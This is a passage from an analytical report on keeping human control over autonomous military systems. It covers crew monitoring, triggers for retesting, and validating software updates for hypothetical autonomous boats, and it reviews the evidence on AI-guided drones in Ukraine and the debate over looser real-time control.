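With 40 vessels in the area, the trials are no longer evidence that the crew can control a blocking manoeuvre, so the watch commander can send the boats out only to observe. The trials may also have included fog and heavy traffic separately but never together, so testers should record the conditions of each run, not just the overall range.

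### Monitoring and debriefing

During service, someone has to monitor the crew as well as the boats. For each action a boat proposes, the log should record what the screen showed and for how long, what the operator did, and whether the boat went ahead without an answer. The Department of Defense requires monitoring for changes in a weapon's environment, data and use that could contribute to failures. Changes in use are the easiest to miss, because a crew's habits can change while the equipment stays the same.

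The debrief compares the log with what the planner predicted and what the crew believed at the time. Suppose a boat backed away from a dinghy, as its orders required and the planner expected, but the operator thought her own command had moved it. Nobody would file an incident report, even though the operator was wrong about what was controlling the boat.

Boardman and McNeish consider this feedback especially important just after a system enters service, and again after retraining or a move to a new setting. They doubt that reviewing one system at a time will be enough. The crew of an allied ship that uses the boats' tracks should therefore attend some of the debriefs.

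Each finding needs an owner and a deadline, or no one will act on it. In *Design Considerations for Future Human-AI Ecosystems*, Metcalfe and van Diggelen (2021) put evaluation at the centre of design instead of at the end, because people and adaptive machines keep changing in response to each other. They expect users to become evaluators and designers too. Operators know which alerts come too late, but they also have an interest in getting fewer alerts. A crew that turns off an annoying alert has changed the system's design without testing the change, so alert settings need an owner, as other limits do.

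### How control erodes

| Change | How people lose control | Signs in the log or the debrief |
|---|---|---|
| New software or a retrained model | Operators and planners still predict the old version | More wrong predictions; operators asking what a boat is doing |
| A new place | The limits and training images suit the old one | More vessels labelled "unknown"; more aborted tasks |
| More boats per operator | Each boat waits longer for attention | Longer gaps between looks at the same boat |
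| Faster tempo | People have less time for each decision | Orders that arrive too late; fewer calls to the commander |
| Trust that outgrows reliability | Operators stop checking | Shorter approval times; no more vetoes; missed planted faults |

Faster approvals and an absence of vetoes can be signs of excessive trust, but operators also approve faster as they become more skilful and stop vetoing when the software improves. To tell the difference, a reviewer can measure the minimum time an experienced operator needs to check the picture. If that is 12 seconds and a third of approvals take less than five, the operators can't have checked the picture before giving those approvals.

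Suppose operators refused 6 per cent of proposals in the trials, but none of the last 150. If their refusal rate were still 6 per cent, the chance of no refusals in 150 proposals would be 0.94¹⁵⁰, or about one in 10,000, so something has probably changed. A second person should then judge the same 150 proposals without time pressure. If that person refuses about nine, the operators have stopped checking. If that person also refuses none, the software has probably improved.

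Small increases are hard to notice, and a navy that adds one boat per operator each year can always say that the new number is close to last year's. It should always compare the new number with the number used in the trials instead.

### Deciding when to retest, restrict or withdraw

The log is useful only if a particular person has to act on it. In the strait, that person should be the fleet commander, backed by a named deputy, since the commander already decides whether the boats patrol. A commander who needs the boats that night will be tempted to call a problem minor, so the evidence should come from testers who work for neither the commander nor the supplier.

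1. Anyone who sees a trigger tells the watch commander, who restricts the affected function immediately.
2. Within a day, the testers report how far the logs differ from the trial results.
3. The fleet commander decides whether to lift the restriction, keep it, order a retest or withdraw the boats, and records the reason.
4. If there is a retest, the testers repeat every part of the trial that the change could affect.
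5. The fleet commander restores the function in writing. Until then, the restriction stays.

| Trigger | Immediate restriction | Before the function returns |
|---|---|---|
| Any change to the software or model | The new version controls no boat | Replay of recorded approaches; a test with crews |
| A condition outside the range in the trials | The boats watch but do not block | Trial runs in that condition |
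| An operator misses three of 20 planted faults | Fewer boats for that operator | Retraining; 20 new faults |
| A boat approaches a vessel when the planner predicted it wouldn't | No boat approaches a vessel unless a person steers it | An explanation; a new prediction test |
| A boat ignores a stop order | All boats with that software return to harbour | A repair; a full retest |

Triggers based on counts have to allow for luck. An operator who misses 5 per cent of faults in the long run has about a 25 per cent chance of missing at least two out of 20, but only about an 8 per cent chance of missing at least three. A single ignored stop order is enough for a trigger, because the next one could kill someone.

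The US directive has a similar list for autonomous weapons. A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Before the 2023 revision, *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called for the Pentagon to define how the review would treat retrained models. The revision doesn't specify how much retraining makes an algorithm "substantially" different, so a designer who adopts this list should add a numerical threshold.

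### A software update in the strait

Suppose the supplier retrains the classifier because it keeps mistaking wooden boats in fog for debris. The testers run both versions on 2,000 recorded images.

| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Vessels labelled wrongly, out of 1,900 | 114 | 51 |
| People in the water missed, out of 100 | 4 | 9 |
| Images labelled correctly overall | 94.1% | 97.0% |

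The new version is better overall but misses more than twice as many people in the water, though this could be chance. Suppose the new version missed seven people whom the old one found, and the old one missed two whom the new one found. If both versions were equally good at finding people in the water, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 per cent of the time. The testers need more images of people in the water before anyone can call the new version safe.

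Images alone can't show how the update affects the crew. If the old version flagged three of 200 vessels as suspicious and the new one flags 12, operators who spend 20 seconds on each flagged vessel will need four minutes instead of one. The thresholds also need checking, because a confidence score of 80 per cent may mean something different after retraining.

The new version should therefore run in the background for several watches, labelling the same pictures as the old one without controlling anything. People then examine the pictures that the two versions label differently, along with a sample that they label the same way, since both may be wrong. Crews repeat the tests that depend on labels. The fleet commander might then approve the new version for labelling vessels and keep the old one for labelling people in the water, if the boats can run both.

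The log must record which version was running. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, US software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require a record of the models, versions and significant datasets developers used to generate or test software. The rules also require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions.

All this is difficult during operations. Fifty-nine runs of 20 minutes take nearly 20 hours in one simulator, and an adversary who has noticed the mistake with wooden boats can exploit it during that time. The navy can save time by keeping a library of recorded approaches ready and repeating only the tests that the change could affect. In the meantime, it can restrict its own boats to watching.

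On 28 September, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on counter-drone systems that shows how a ministry might speed up approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials are to grant interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the system. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so designers should check the current text.

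A time-limited approval would suit the strait because it lapses unless someone renews it. Deciding whether a change is "material" is difficult, and the person who wants to use the boats that night shouldn't decide alone. "The same use" should mean the same kind of water and an equally trained crew.

### What the war in Ukraine shows

In Ukraine, jamming, the loss of operators and large numbers of targets make human control harder to maintain. Much of what is known comes from soldiers, officials and manufacturers with an interest in how their weapons are perceived.

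Russian jamming often cuts the link just before a drone hits, so many Ukrainian drones have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target in the video, and software then tracks it and steers the drone into it even if the link fails. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, described this to Business Insider, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* describes the add-on module, which is sometimes just a camera and a chip. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June 2026 that people still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. These accounts agree, so machine guidance in the last stage is well documented.

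The benefit of AI guidance is less certain. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher who once advised the Ukrainian government, reported that it raises the hit rate from 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. According to Euromaidan Press, the software guides the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. The same article mentions a three- or fourfold improvement, which matches those hit rates only if the old rate was close to 20 per cent. Breaking Defense's *Air Warfare* (2025) put the number of such drones at about 10,000, or 0.5 per cent of purchases, but cautioned that the total might be much higher. Bondar estimated that Ukraine wanted AI guidance in at least half the drones it bought in 2025, but there was no published target.

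The hit rate doesn't measure whether the operator chose the right target, and its rise from about 15 to about 75 per cent applies to mistaken choices too. The drone still carries out a person's decision, as a guided torpedo does, but if the link fails, the operator can't call it off. At 100 km/h, the last 1,000 metres take 36 seconds, long enough for a bus to stop beside the target.

Ukrainian forces also keep live control of some drones by steering them through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which leaves no radio signal to jam. These drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth, according to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026). The figure covers only one force, and the cable limits how far a drone can fly, but the shift suggests that forces can sometimes counter jamming without giving drones more autonomy.

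Accounts conflict over whether some drones choose their own targets. Zhluktenko says every system now in use keeps significant human involvement, especially in choosing targets. But Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of drones towards a rough area and have AI direct them onto Russian military targets as they find them. *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026) reports his comments, which concern a drone called the Hornet. Footage from a Ukrainian unit fits Zhluktenko's account better. The journalist Julian Roepcke, in Forsal.pl's *Kijów demoluje logistykę Rosjan. To sprawka "Hornetów"*, says the software marks possible targets in green, and the one the operator chooses to attack turns red.

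Both accounts may be accurate if the operator's role depends on contact with the drone. An expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says that an operator can guide a drone to the target area, and that the drone can search for and identify the target itself if contact is lost. Under the US directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks the individual truck, but not if the operator picks only a general class of vehicle. By that definition, a Hornet hunting for trucks on its own would be an autonomous weapon.

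The best-supported report of a drone choosing its own target is of a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators said that people sent it to the area and it then picked its target, according to IBTimes Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. Recovered drones contained Nvidia minicomputers and had no communication antennas. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that investigators also found unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. This is good evidence that no pilot was steering at the end, although it comes largely from one side in the war. The investigators thought the drone was most likely aiming at propane tanks, but this is less certain.

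A Russian claim about the Hornet has much less support. The Russian state media article *Эксперт объяснил принцип наведения американских дронов Hornet* (Feshchuk, 2026) reports that a Russian drone designer said Hornets use AI to target civilian buses. But in the remarks it quotes, he says only that a bus could be hit, and he cites no incident.

The evidence on operator losses is mostly anecdotal. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief reports that one unnamed brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week. It quotes Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as wanting to remove operators from the battlefield, first by letting them work from anywhere in the country and eventually through full autonomy. Operators who work farther from the front are safer and can still control the system in real time, as long as the communications link holds. The article also reports that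 armed ground robots held frontline positions for 45 days, and these too were remotely controlled.

The article also says that Avengers, a Ukrainian system that analyses video, can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, and raises the question of whether human checks have become a fiction. That is one every 50 seconds around the clock, far too many for one person to check. But 20 analysts working 40 hours a week would have four minutes for each. To judge whether people are rubber-stamping targets, one also needs to know how many people check them and how long they take.

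Before the Zaporizhzhia strike, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* concluded that fully autonomous warfare remained an aspiration and that human oversight was still critical in decisions to engage. This still seems right for most drones, but the strike suggests there are now exceptions.

### The argument over looser control

The first military argument for looser real-time control is that tight control endangers people. Operators near the front can be killed, and a drone that loses its link may miss the vehicle that is shelling a town. The Cipher Brief argues that if a person had to approve every interception in a mass drone attack, more soldiers and civilians could die. It cites Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without individual approval. Fatigue, distress and overload also slow drone pilots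 down and lead to mistakes, according to *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military* (Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro, 2026). Rules that take months to change can leave soldiers with outdated defences. Hegseth said in a speech that the lesson of Ukraine was to build a system that adapts as well as possible (Voice of America, *Глава Пентагону оголосив про створення командування автономної війни, враховуючи досвід України*).

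The humanitarian case for human control starts with the people near the target, who have no say in how much risk the attacker accepts. A classifier may recognise a fuel tank correctly and still not detect the student standing beside it. The risk grows with the number of identifications. If 1 per cent of 12,000 were wrong each week, there would be 120 mistakes, and copies of the same software would tend to repeat them. Zampaglione and colleagues also warn of an accountability gap, in which legal and moral responsibility no longer coincide. According to NDTV, even the revised US targeting doctrine, in which AI is expected to speed up operations, says that relying on AI exclusively "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas".

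The two sides often have different weapons in mind. The military case is strong for interceptors, because an incoming drone carries nobody and waiting could get people killed, although debris can still hurt people below. It is fairly strong for a target lock, because a person has already chosen the target. It is much weaker for a drone that searches a road or a town for a type of object. Jamming and a shortage of operators explain why a commander would want such a drone, but neither makes it better at recognising who is nearby. Cables and remote control rooms can also help with some of these problems.

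If jamming became this heavy in the strait, the fleet commander could reasonably extend the time the boats may watch without a review from 30 minutes to two hours. By the earlier calculation, each boat's risk of meeting an uncovered situation before the next review would rise from 5 to 18 per cent, so the longer interval should not apply to blocking. The extension should end when the jamming stops, even if the crew has come to prefer less frequent reviews.
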